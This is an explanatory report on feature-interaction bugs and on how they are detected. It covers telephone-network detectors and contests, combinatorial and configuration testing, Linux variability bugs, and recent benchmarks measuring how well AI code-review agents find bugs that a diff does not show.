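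Leaving out durations also made the detector examine some impossible cases. For example, a person who receives a call and hangs up has a short period in which to pick up again, and the detector allowed any number of actions by other features during that period. The combinations were already large. A group of calls in which one person had Three-Way Calling had 200 transitions, and one in which a person had Call Waiting had 1,000. A group with both features, on different people's phones, had more than 5,000.

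All 11 successes came from general signs of interference, which is encouraging for finding unforeseen interactions. But Braithwaite and Atlee took their classes from an existing taxonomy, so the detector looks for kinds of interaction that engineers already knew. The benchmark can't show how well it would detect other kinds. *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services* (Kolberg and Magill, 2002) points out that even researchers looking for unknown interactions have to test their methods on known ones, because otherwise they couldn't tell how well the methods perform.

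### The detection contests

The first contest came closer to a real test, because entrants had to analyse features the organisers had specified for the occasion. According to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000), six contestants submitted entries in 1998. They had five months to analyse ten features, then about two weeks to analyse two more. *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000) adds that they had to use automated tools and look for interactions between pairs of features in the requirements. A committee judged the entries against its own list of interactions it believed existed.

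The winner was Lutess, a testing tool that its co-developer describes in du Bousquet (1999), *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking*. Lutess ran a simulated telephone network with four users and chose their actions at random, within physical limits. For instance, a user couldn't hang up twice without picking up in between. Lutess checked the network's behavior against properties that the team wrote from the informal descriptions of the features. It ran about a million test cases for each of 78 configurations of one or two features.

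Lutess reported 83 interactions. Du Bousquet writes that three-quarters of them were valid and 14 were invalid, which leaves a few unexplained, and that the tool missed 19. Lutess therefore found between 76% and 79% of the valid interactions, depending on whether the unexplained ones count as valid.

Most of the invalid reports came from disagreements about what the features were for. One feature, Teen Line, blocks outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. The team inferred that the subscriber should never have to pay for a call made in those hours without the code. But if the subscriber also forwards incoming calls, the network charges the subscriber for the forwarded part, even during homework hours. Lutess reported this as a violation, but the committee didn't consider it one.

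The properties also explain the missed interactions. Hanging up ends the call with most features, but a Call Waiting subscriber who hangs up may still have another caller on hold, so Call Waiting and a second feature can handle the same action differently. The team had no property about when a call ends, because the descriptions had always left that implicit, and it missed these interactions even with a million test cases per configuration.

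How the team combined features also affected what it found. At first, when two features were active at once, the simulation used only the output of the one with higher priority. This hid one of the interactions between call forwarding and Calling Number Display, in which the caller's number appears on the phone of the person who has forwarded the call. The team then merged the outputs, so that two different messages produced an undefined one. The interaction reappeared, and because any undefined message was a sign of conflict, the team could detect conflicts without writing a property for either feature.

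Du Bousquet also tried a model checker, Lesar, on 12 pairs of features. It ran out of time or memory on four of them. Testing had found 12 interactions in the 12 pairs, and Lesar confirmed six of them. But for the pairs it could handle, Lesar could prove that a property always held, which testing can't do. The computer had only 128 megabytes of memory, so a modern one might handle all 12 pairs. Larger combinations would still run into state explosion.

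The organisers of the second contest, in 2000, encouraged entrants to consider interactions among three features as well as two. *Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)* (Kolberg, Magill and colleagues, 2000) reports that the contest attracted several submissions.

### Filtering out unlikely pairs

A telephone switch with 300 features has 44,850 feature pairs, far too many to analyse individually in detail. Filtering is a quick, rough check that discards the pairs least likely to interact. European telephone companies, including Deutsche Telekom and France Telecom, made it the second of four steps in a process they designed between 1995 and 1997. Engineers would first update the descriptions of their services, then filter the combinations, analyse the rest in detail and solve the problems they found.

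Kolberg and Magill's filter describes a feature only by the person whose line triggers it and the change it makes to a connection. Call forwarding, for example, belongs to B and turns "A to B" into "A to C". Call screening belongs to A and turns "A to B" into "A to an announcement". The filter compares two features at a time, trying every way of assigning the people to the roles, and applies six rules. One rule reports a pair if both features belong to the same person and respond to the same connection. Another does so if each feature's result triggers the other, which could cause an endless loop. A third, which catches forwarding and screening, reports a pair if one feature redirects a call to a connection that the other would block.

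To stay this simple, the filter leaves out time and data. It assumes, for instance, that a screening list always blocks the call, so it will report pairs that never conflict. These false alarms create some work later, but a wrongly discarded pair is worse because nobody examines it again. On the soup company's site, a filter of this kind would probably discard the change and resend features, because users trigger them with different clicks and neither triggers the other. They interact only through the address on file, which is data the filter leaves out.

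Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes (2005), in *Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS*, tried filtering at Mitel, which was designing an internet telephone system. They described each feature by its preconditions, triggering events and results, and listed facts that contradict each other, such as a user being both busy and idle. Their filter found 43 potential conflicts among nine features.

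The tool then generated tests to find out which of these were real. In one test, Bob forwards all his calls to Dave, but also forwards calls to Carol when Bob is busy. Either feature could plausibly handle a call that arrives while Bob is busy. In Mitel's design, the call always went to Dave.

Six of the nine features had a specification detailed enough to test, and the tests found no real interactions among them. Mitel's designers already knew about the potential conflicts and had avoided them, so the result doesn't show that the filter can find interactions experienced designers have overlooked. Gorse and colleagues regard the method as a success, and their industrial partner was satisfied enough to apply for a patent. The researchers concede that filtering may miss interactions, and their filter checked only two features at a time.

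### Detecting conflicts while the system runs

A runtime feature manager is a program that monitors calls in progress and intervenes when features conflict. Its appeal grew as governments opened telephone networks to competition. Calder and colleagues expected companies to keep the details of their services secret, so two services might run together on a live network before anyone could test the combination.

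Early feature managers used tables that listed which pairs of features could safely run together. People filled in these tables, so the managers could only handle interactions that someone had already considered. Tsang and Magill instead ran each feature alone in an isolated network, recorded its behaviour and gave the records to the feature manager.

Marples and Magill designed a manager that needs no information in advance. It treats any attempt by two features to handle the same event as an interaction. It then uses rollback, undoing what a feature has done, to explore the possible outcomes, and commits to one according to a fixed order of precedence. If call waiting and call forwarding both respond to a second call, the manager can detect the conflict even if nobody has tried the two features together.

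But choosing well is difficult when the manager has no information about what the features are for. Many designers simply had the manager end the call. Calder and colleagues think this may be reasonable because a single call is cheap, and a more sophisticated solution could still confuse users. The same approach would be a poor choice for a payment or a car's brakes. The manager also slows the network because it has to inspect calls as they happen.

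A manager that only checks whether two features try to handle the same event would also miss the soup company's bug, because the change feature finishes before the user clicks "resend".

### What the field achieved

In 2002, Calder and colleagues asked whether this research had brought any significant advance. They said formal methods had greatly improved researchers' understanding of the problem, so they rejected as too simple the pessimistic answer that it remained unsolved and "we have failed thus far". But they found most experiments were small and used interactions researchers already knew about.

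There was little evidence from industry. Only four of the 17 software-engineering techniques in the review had industrial-scale results. The reviewers found two apparent industrial uses of runtime methods, one of them a Mitel product in which features negotiate by writing their intended actions to a shared space. They assumed that telephone companies were using some of the research, but the companies were reluctant to discuss their methods. One exception was Holzmann and Smith's use of a model checker on parts of a Lucent telephone server.

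Some evidence suggests that detectors can find interactions nobody had predicted. Calder and colleagues report that tools in the two contests found unexpected ones, though they don't say how many. Au and Atlee mention that researchers at BT, the British telephone company, found previously unknown interactions by simulating features. The BT researchers apparently inspected the simulated calls by hand, so they could recognise a wrong result without having predicted it or written a rule against it. This method is less thorough than searching every state.

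Calder and colleagues suggested that general criteria, such as nondeterminism, may work better than listed properties for detecting unforeseen interactions. The Waterloo and Lutess results fit this suggestion, but it remains unproven because nobody knows how many unforeseen interactions the tools missed.

### Cars, homes and other software

The same problem appears wherever people combine features that others built separately. Calder and colleagues describe a thief who hits the front of a parked car. The safety system treats the impact as an accident and unlocks the doors so that rescuers can reach the passengers, which lets the thief in. The researchers thought manufacturers might be able to test every combination of a car's features, because manufacturers know them all, but only until cars connected to the internet and outside services could affect them.

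In a connected home, services from different companies can control the same appliance, or separate appliances that affect one another. For example, one service might open the windows when the air is stale while another turns up the heating because the room is getting cold. Each does its job, but together they waste energy. Neither service sends the other a signal, so a detector would have to know that open windows cool a room to catch the conflict.

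Research on the problem continued after telephone companies were no longer central to it. *Feature Interactions* (2014), from a week-long research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, still called the problem "a major threat to modularity", the practice of building software from separate parts.

Some later tools help people look for interactions without written specifications. *Exploring feature interactions without specifications* (2018) presents VarXplorer, which observes a running program and graphs how its features affect one another, including which ones suppress or require others. In an experiment with 24 people, those who had the graphs identified suspicious interactions more than three times as fast. Developers still have to decide whether an interaction is a bug. On the soup company's site, a graph linking the change and resend features through the address on file would have given engineers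 a reason to look at the pair.

### What the record suggests about AI reviewers

If AI reviewers resemble these detectors, they will be good at detecting when two features compete for the same event or resource, but will often miss violations of assumptions everyone takes for granted. They will also report many combinations that are harmless or intended. The 43 potential conflicts at Mitel and the argument over Teen Line suggest that deciding which reports matter will take someone a lot of time.

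Language models differ from the telephone tools in several ways, some of which favour the models. The telephone tools could analyse only what a person had translated into their notation, which accounts for seven of the Waterloo detector's 12 misses. A language model can read code, billing rules and customer instructions directly. It can also use facts that are missing from the specification, such as that hanging up normally ends a call or that an open window cools a room. A model might therefore have suggested the property that the Lutess team forgot.

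However, the older tools were far more systematic than an AI reviewer that only reads the code. If the reviewer reports nothing, it may have missed the dangerous sequence of actions. An agent can reduce this disadvantage by writing and running a tool like Lutess, but it then also needs properties for the tool to check.

The old benchmark is no longer a good test of which of these differences matters most. Its interactions were published in 1993, and papers have explained many of them in detail, so the answers are probably in language models' training data. A fair test would use features that are not in that data, and at least some rules that only the system's owner knows.

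## How many components must combine to trigger a bug

Most of the telephone detectors compared features two at a time, which is enough only if few bugs need three or more to trigger them. Nobody can test every combination in a large program. Thirty on/off options give 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) configurations, which would take 34 years to test at one per second.

There are far fewer combinations of two or three settings. Thirty on/off options form 435 pairs with four settings each, for a total of 1,740 pairwise settings. They also form 4,060 groups of three with eight settings each, for a total of 32,480 three-way settings. In general, n options with v values each have C(n, t) × vᵗ settings of t options, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t options from n. A t-way interaction is a behaviour that appears only when t particular settings occur together. If nearly all bugs are two-way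 or three-way interactions, testers can ignore most of the billion configurations.

Even pairs of components can create a lot of work for engineers. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) covers eight common telephone features, including Call Waiting, Three-Way Calling and the emergency number 911. Engineers had already specified 37 interactions across 20 of the 28 possible pairs. Someone had decided what should happen in each case, so these interactions aren't bugs. For example, when Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling would both respond to a press of the phone's hook, the network usually turns one of them off. Eight popular features may not be typical, but the count suggests that deciding what each pair should do can take more work than running the tests.

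### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every setting of every t options at least once. It can be small because each test covers many combinations. With three options A, B and C, and 0 for off and 1 for on, the tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover every pair of settings:

| Test | Setting of A and B | Setting of A and C | Setting of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
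| 011 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 101 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 110 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The column for each pair contains all four possible settings, using four tests instead of the eight needed to cover every configuration. But none of the four tests turns on all three options, so they miss a fault that occurs only at 111.

The reduction in tests grows quickly. Eight tests can cover all 1,740 pairwise settings of 30 on/off options. In the first test, every option is off. In the other seven, each option is on exactly four times, and no two options are on in the same four tests, which is possible because there are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven. Any two options are on together at least once, since two groups of four can't fit into seven tests without overlapping. Because the groups differ, each option is also on at least once while the other is off.

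According to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, 13 tests can cover every combination of settings for any three of 10 on/off options, which have 1,024 configurations in total. For 34 options, which have 17 billion configurations, 33 tests are enough. The number of tests needed to cover every combination of t options grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of options and v is the number of values each can take. Adding options therefore adds few tests, but raising t by one multiplies the number of tests by about v.

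Some combinations are impossible, so the tests have to avoid them. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can use three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. One rule excludes two of the 36 combinations, and nine tests cover every valid pair of options.

*SeqTG* (2026) reports that pairwise testing is particularly popular in industry. Tests that engineers design in other ways may already cover most pairs of settings. In NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples*, one set of tests for spacecraft control software covered 94% of two-way combinations of settings, 83% of three-way combinations and 54% of five-way combinations. A covering array would therefore add most for bugs that need several settings at once.

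### How many factors real failures need

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data. For each failure, they counted the conditions, or factors, that had to hold. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two. The NIST guide combines their results with those of other studies:

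| Software | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 4 |
| NASA scientific database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Mozilla web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 6 |
| Apache web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 6 |
| Network security software | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 5 |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance module (planted errors) | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 5 |

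Two factors were enough to trigger most failures in every row, but pairwise testing could have missed 3% to 47% of the failures, depending on the row. Three-way testing would have missed at most 13% in the five sets of real failures. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei also report on 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let attackers make a service unavailable. Of these, 93% needed only one factor and none needed more than three.

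Based on such data, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations. It calls the result "effectively exhaustive", but adds that this isn't guaranteed to find every defect. For 20 inputs with ten possible values each, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate that covering all four-way combinations takes about 20,000 tests, which a computer would have to generate. Exhaustive testing would take 10²⁰.

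More recent evidence supports the general approach. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests on eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations that a set covers predicts how well it detects faults.

The main weakness of the NIST figures is that they come mostly from failures people noticed and described. The medical data cover only 109 of 342 recalls, because the other reports didn't give enough detail to count the conditions. A failure that needs six unusual conditions may happen so rarely that nobody reports it, or so unpredictably that nobody can explain it. The planted errors don't have this problem, and they have the lowest percentages for two, three and four factors. But they cover only one module and may not resemble real errors.

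Factors are also not the same as components. In one of the guide's examples, code fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. This bug requires two factors, but both conditions are in the same piece of code. The Spark job that failed because HDFS reported the size of compressed files as −1 required two components but arguably only one factor, a compressed file. The percentages therefore show how many settings testers should combine, but not how many components a typical bug involves.

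### Optional features in Linux and other systems

Studies of configurable software come closer to counting components, because each option usually adds or removes a feature. *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski, 2014) collects bugs that occur only in some configurations. *Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems* (Abal, Melo and colleagues, 2017) extends the collection to 98 by adding bugs from the Apache web server, the BusyBox Unix tools and Marlin, which controls 3D printers.

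Of the 98 bugs, 41 depended on one option, 35 on two, 17 on three and the other five on four or five. In one Linux bug, the kernel reserved memory for a set of locks if any of three options was on, but never released it if a fourth option was also on. At least 30 of the Linux bugs involved an option defined outside the part of the kernel where the bug occurred, and most Linux developers work on only one part.

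An option can also cause a bug by being off. Abal and colleagues illustrate this with a short program that sets x to 1 and later divides 2 by x. One option adds 1 to x before the division, and another subtracts 1. If only the subtracting option is on, x is 0 and the program crashes. Half of the 98 bugs needed at least one option to be off.

Many of these are not strictly interaction bugs. The subtracting option crashes the program when it is the only option on, so it fails its own requirement. In the study's breakdown, only 33 of the 98 bugs needed two or more options to be on together, and 25 of those needed exactly two. This is the closest thing to a direct count of how many features must combine, and it suggests that two are usually enough. But the researchers warn against drawing statistical conclusions from their sample because it includes only bugs that developers had found, reported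 and fixed.

The researchers also propose a simple method of testing each configuration that has every option on except one. These tests would have found 94 of the 98 bugs, while a single configuration with everything on would have found 49. They got the idea from the Linux bugs, but it would also have found 53 of the 55 bugs from the other three systems. Linux had 16,490 options, so it would need at most that many configurations. In a comparison by Medeiros and colleagues that the study cites, this method found more bugs in large systems than pairwise testing, and none of the t-way methods could handle the whole Linux kernel.

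Apel and colleagues looked for larger combinations. They define the order of an interaction as the number of interacting features minus one, so a pair has order one. They also distinguish internal interactions, which appear in a program's code or control flow, from external ones, which affect what the program does or how fast it runs. In the Linux kernel, they found code whose inclusion depends on a particular combination of up to 34 options, which is an interaction of order 33. High-order external interactions were rare.

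This could mean that complicated code seldom leads to complicated failures, but the comparison is weak because each kind of interaction came from a different program. The performance data, for example, came from nine Apache features, so no interaction could have an order above eight. Apel and colleagues call their results preliminary and note that developers of mature systems may already have resolved many interactions.

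Product-line analysis, also called family-based analysis, checks many configurations at once instead of requiring a choice among them. A tool analyzes shared code once and splits its analysis only where an option makes a difference. In the division example, it would start with x = 1 in all four configurations. After the two optional steps, it would record that x is 2 if only the adding option is on, 0 if only the subtracting option is on, and 1 otherwise. It could then report the division by zero and the exact condition that causes it. Adding 30 options that don't affect x would multiply the number of configurations by a billion but leave the result the same. In 2017, Abal and colleagues considered such tools experimental and too slow to scan the long history of a system like Linux.

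### What combination tests leave out

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo say their argument holds only if the software doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and its variables have few possible values. The soup company's bug doesn't meet the first condition because it depends on the order of events. Every test with both the change and resend features on would include the right pair, but the bug appears only if the spammer uses them in the right order. A test that uses change, resend and confirm once each can run them in six orders, and only change, then resend, then confirm breaks the rule.

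The NIST guide has a chapter on sequence-covering arrays, which testers can use to apply the same idea to the order of events. But bugs can also depend on timing, which is distinct from order. The DynamoDB outage happened because one Enactor was delayed long enough for the other to overtake it and start its clean-up. A test with the same programs and settings would have passed if both Enactors had run at normal speed.

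When there are too many values to try, testers usually divide them into classes and test one value from each, assuming the program treats all values in a class alike. This can miss bugs that only certain values trigger. In the FFmpeg flaw, the slice number had to reach 65,535. A tester who divided videos into those with few slices and those with many might have picked 100 for "many" and missed the flaw.

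Combination tests also need a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether a result is correct. NIST's *Our Research Program* says these tests can detect a significant number of faults without a conventional oracle. But a tester who didn't know the rule wouldn't recognize the soup company's bug even after running the spammer's exact steps.

### Language models and combination tests

Before a tool can generate a covering array, someone has to list the options, their values and the combinations that can't occur. *Combinatorial Test Design Model Creation using Large Language Models* (Furman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) reports early trials at IBM in which language models easily supplied the options and values for common testing scenarios. Further prompts helped to identify possible interactions and constraints. This division of labour seems sensible because an ordinary program can then guarantee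 that the tests cover every pair. But if the language model leaves out an option, the tests won't vary it.

Researchers are also trying language models on sequences of events. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models* (2026) tests five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on writing test paths through diagrams of a system's states. The largest of the four diagrams describes a commercial test-management platform and has 129 states and 259 transitions. Algorithms can already find paths through a finished diagram, so language models might be more useful for drawing one from a system's code and requirements.

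In the most detailed recent experiment, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues asked models to find configuration-dependent bugs directly. *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (2026) used 5,000 short C programs with one to five on/off options. The researchers compiled every configuration (at most 32 per program) and found that 2,665 programs failed to compile in at least one.

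GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, flagged 97% of the faulty programs. It also wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, nearly always because it treated a compiler warning as an error. TypeChef, a product-line analysis tool, raised no false alarms but found only 24% of the faulty programs. In this experiment, TypeChef checked only syntax, and many of the errors were of other kinds, such as missing names.

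The model identified far more of the failing configurations when it described them with a condition than when it listed them individually. Its conditions, such as one option being on and another off, covered 99.4% of the failing configurations. Its lists named 29.5%, though the prompt had asked for only a minimal list. Product-line tools also describe configurations with conditions, but they derive the conditions systematically, whereas a model's answer still needs checking.

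Every bug-free test program happened to contain a `#define` instruction and no buggy one did, so a reviewer could have scored 100% without understanding the code. Gheyi and colleagues added or removed the instruction in 200 programs, and the model's answers changed about as often as they did after unrelated edits. This suggests the model probably didn't rely on this clue, although it may have used others.

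Programs this small hardly need a language model, since a compiler can try all 32 configurations. Real projects have too many configurations for that. In a second experiment, Codex with GPT-5.5 examined 100 files from five real projects, including BusyBox and the encryption library OpenSSL, and could consult the rest of each project. Each file contained one known fault that only some configurations exposed. The agent reported four of the five historical bugs and 90 of the 95 planted ones, for a total of 94. Because every file had a fault, the experiment doesn't measure how many false alarms the agent would raise in ordinary use.

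These results are encouraging for the optimists, since the agent found most of the faults without compiling every configuration. But the task was easier than finding an interaction bug like the soup company's, because the researchers pointed the agent at the right file and a compiler can confirm each fault. In the paper's main example, adapted from BusyBox, one option uses a data type that exists only if a second option is also on. Compiling the program with only the first option on produces an error message, whereas the soup company's site runs without showing an error.

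## How well AI reviewers find bugs that the changed lines do not show

In the experiment on BusyBox and OpenSSL, the researchers told the agent which file to examine. A diff also shows a reviewer where to start looking, but it can mislead, because new code may look correct and still break something elsewhere, such as an unchanged function that relies on the old behaviour. Opinions differ on how well agents find such bugs.

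The most detailed evidence comes from CRBugBench, a benchmark that Yang, He and colleagues published in October 2026. It gives review agents old changes that each contained a bug and measures how often their reviews identify it.

### From a fixed bug to a review task

The researchers collected bugs from 98 popular GitHub projects in two ways. Half of the 1,000 public tasks use bugs that human reviewers caught before merging. To find these, the researchers started with 1.4 million review discussions and discarded comments that came from bots or that developers had rejected. They sampled 8,639 of the rest, and a language model removed those that weren't about bugs, such as comments on style or naming. This left 865 bugs, from which they drew 500 tasks.

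The other half use bugs that people found after merging. The researchers traced each bug back from its repair with a method called SZZ, which relies on version-control records of which change last edited each line. They looked up the lines that the repair had altered or deleted and picked the pull request that had last edited the largest share of them. This can pick the wrong pull request, for example when someone has only tidied up a line since the bug appeared. A language model therefore checked whether each pull request had really introduced the bug, which cut 1,168 pairs of repair and pull request to 736. Removing vague or mismatched bug reports left 689.

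The agent can't see the project's later history and isn't told that the change contains a bug. Three language models then vote on whether any of its ranked findings matches the known bug. The researchers checked 40 reviews by hand and almost always agreed with the vote. They also examined 40 of the bugs and judged 37 valid, so a few of the tasks may be impossible.

The same method produced another 800 tasks from two private repositories at one large company. These repositories average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the public projects.

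### What the agents caught

The main score counts only an agent's top five findings, because developers won't read a long list. The table shows the results for four of the ten models on the public tasks. The last two columns average the results for the two kinds of bug.

| Model | Bugs found before merging | Bugs found after merging | Average, top five findings | Average, top finding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
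| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 36% |

The best score rose by 24 percentage points in the five months between the releases of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5 in July. Part of this improvement comes from Opus 5 reporting about six findings per review, compared with just over two for Opus 4.6. When only the top finding is counted, the gain is only about six points. Still, some of the extra findings identified the actual bug, because a finding doesn't count otherwise.

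The bugs found after merging are harder to catch, since human reviewers had already missed them. Opus 5 still caught nearly two-thirds of them, which is good evidence that agents can find bugs people overlook. Its reviews cost an average of $2.97 each across all the public tasks.

### Visible and hidden bugs

A language model labelled each bug as visible in the diff or hidden. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changes the odds of detection when the others stay the same. Besides visibility, the factors included the size of the change, the severity of the bug and the model doing the review.

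The odds of detection were 2.62 times as high for visible bugs as for hidden ones. This doesn't mean that agents were 2.62 times as likely to catch them. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If p is the probability of catching a hidden bug, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the probability of catching an otherwise similar visible bug is:

2.62p / (1 − p + 2.62p)

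If an agent catches 50% of hidden bugs, its odds of catching one are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. With an odds ratio of 2.62, its odds for visible bugs are 2.62, so it catches 2.62 / 3.62, or 72%, of them. For an agent that catches 80% of hidden bugs, the odds rise from 4 to about 10.5, so it catches 91% of visible bugs. The same odds ratio therefore means a difference of 22 percentage points for the weaker agent and 11 for the stronger one.

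Agents are clearly worse at finding bugs that the changed lines do not show than bugs that they do, but they still find many of the hidden ones. The real difference may be larger than the measured one, because people and the language model didn't always agree on which bugs were visible, and wrong labels tend to shrink the measured difference between two groups.

Agents also did worse on large changes and on pull requests that fixed another bug, where the odds of detection were about half those for new features. The researchers suspect that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it might break. That would be a serious weakness in finding interaction bugs, since a fix can work as intended and still break an assumption elsewhere in the code.

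### The drop on private code

On the company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, but adjusting for this difference accounted for only a fifth of the drop.

By a rough calculation, an agent that caught 72% of visible bugs and 50% of hidden ones in both the public and private sets would catch about 60% of all public bugs and 55% of all private ones. The different mix of bugs therefore lowers the overall rate by only about five points, so agents must also do worse on private bugs than on public bugs of the same kind.

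The researchers suggest that private code requires specialised knowledge that isn't in the models' training data. Models have probably seen much of the public code in training, and perhaps some of the fixes. If so, the public scores overstate how well agents would review unfamiliar software. The private results are more relevant to a company like the soup company, because its code and rules would both be new to the model.

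### Where reviews go wrong

In runs by six leading models, the agent opened the file containing the bug 95.6% of the time. It reported a problem in that file in 80.2% of runs, but described the right bug in only 56.2%. In about 15% of runs, it opened the file but reported nothing there, and in 24% it reported only other problems there. Opus 5 did better, describing the right bug in 75% of runs.

Agents therefore fail mostly at working out what is wrong. The 95.6% figure is weaker evidence about their ability to search, because the pull request usually changes the faulty file. For a bug that depends on two files, an agent could open the changed one and never look at the other.

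Agents spent 39% of their turns reading files, 36% searching, and only about 8% running code. Opus 5 ran code slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its reviews were longer, with a median of 35 turns compared with 17. In one review of the program GitExtensions, Opus 5 installed the development tools and built a small test, which proved that a required library file was missing from the finished product.

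Some agents also assumed that the code or its description was correct. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both described what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

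The same habit could hide the soup company's bug if a comment beside the resend code said that registration had already checked the address.

### More effort and a human reviewer

Raising the effort setting of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, from lowest to highest increased its detection rate from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. Asking for a comprehensive list of findings raised the scores of several models by about five points at little or no extra cost, but it didn't help Opus 5, which already wrote long lists.

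Running several agents cost much more and usually helped less. Combining reviews from three different models worked no better than combining three from the same model, which fits the earlier evidence that different models make the same mistakes. The researchers don't report whether any of this helped more with hidden bugs than with visible ones.

Adding human reviewers to Opus 5 would raise the share of bugs caught to 82.1%, according to the researchers. This figure follows from the benchmark's design, in which human reviewers caught all of the bugs in half of the tasks and none in the other half, so they score 50% on their own. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that humans missed, and the average of 100% and 64.2% is 82.1%.

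The calculation assumes that people would review just as carefully when they have an agent's findings, but they might not. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Rosalia Tufano and colleagues (2025) in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems, but they didn't find a larger number of serious ones or save time. The experiment used older models, so better reviews from newer ones might help more.

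People and agents seem to notice different things. In CRBugBench, people were better at catching problems that would make code hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. But the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody found, so it can't measure whether any combination of reviewers would catch them.

### Why these benchmarks contain few interaction bugs

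A bug that the changed lines don't show may be an ordinary mistake rather than an interaction bug. CRBugBench doesn't count interaction bugs separately, and its method probably excludes many of them because it requires each bug to be traced to a single change.

Suppose the soup company's engineers had closed the loophole by editing the code that confirms accounts. SZZ would trace the bug to the pull request that added that code. Since the code was correct at the time, the language model should reject the pair, and the bug would not enter the benchmark. If the engineers had edited the resend feature instead, and it was the later of the two features, the bug could have become a good test. So whether the benchmark includes an interaction bug can depend on where engineers fixed it.

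*CR-Bench-v2* has stricter filters. It excludes bugs that require outside context and those whose repaired lines came from more than one pull request, which reduced 500 candidate bugs to 174. Even on these easier cases, the best reviewers found only about a third of the bugs. These reviewers used older models, such as GPT-5.2, that saw the diff but couldn't explore the project, which probably explains much of the difference from CRBugBench.

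*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,269 tasks built from pull requests that went through several rounds of review. The researchers found that models did worse as the number of rounds grew, partly because they lost track of earlier problems. But the researchers removed any pull request that later turned out to have introduced a bug, so the benchmark contains only problems that human reviewers noticed.

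*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap across 104 papers from 2015 to 2025. Of the datasets from before language models, 27% had a separate task for understanding a change, which includes working out what else it affects. Only one of the 31 newer datasets did. No review benchmark found so far isolates bugs that arise between separate services.

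### Security flaws that involve several files

The closest substitute is SecPRBench, a set of 265 real changes that introduced security flaws into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on it in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* A different team created CRBugBench.

For most of the flaws, the researchers had an input that triggered the failure. They ran it on the program before the change, after the change and after the repair, and accepted the case if only the middle version failed. This is more reliable than assuming that the last edit to a line introduced the flaw. An agent gets credit only if it explains what causes the flaw, so a vague warning about the right line doesn't count.

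Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 Sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%, a statistical tie. The researchers also listed the files needed to understand each flaw. Across all eight models, agents found 69.6% of the flaws that required one file but only 38.5% of those that required five or more.

This difference remained among changes of similar size, so it probably isn't just because larger changes are harder to review. In changes to two to five files, agents detected 76.5% of flaws that involved one file and 55.1% of flaws that involved more. This is the best evidence so far that agents do worse when the cause of a bug is spread across files, although flaws that involve many files may also be harder in other ways.

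One flaw was in Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs. These programs store some of their data in tables, which they can define or import. Wasmtime can number all of a program's tables together, or only the ones the program defines. A change made the function that fills a table expect a number that counts only defined tables, but one existing caller still passed a number that counts all of them. If a program imports two tables and defines one, the defined table is number 2 among all the tables, counting from 0, but number 0 among the defined ones. The function could therefore use the wrong table.

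The caller in Wasmtime's bug wasn't in the diff, so a reviewer had to find it and compare the two numbering systems. The flaw resembles an interaction bug because the caller worked until the function changed. One could still blame the change alone, since its author should have updated every caller.

As in CRBugBench, most failures were wrong diagnoses. In 68% of misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that was part of the flaw but explained it incorrectly. Agents also found only 51.5% of logic errors, compared with 73.1% of memory errors. This gap matters for business software, where interaction bugs are more likely to be logic errors than memory errors.

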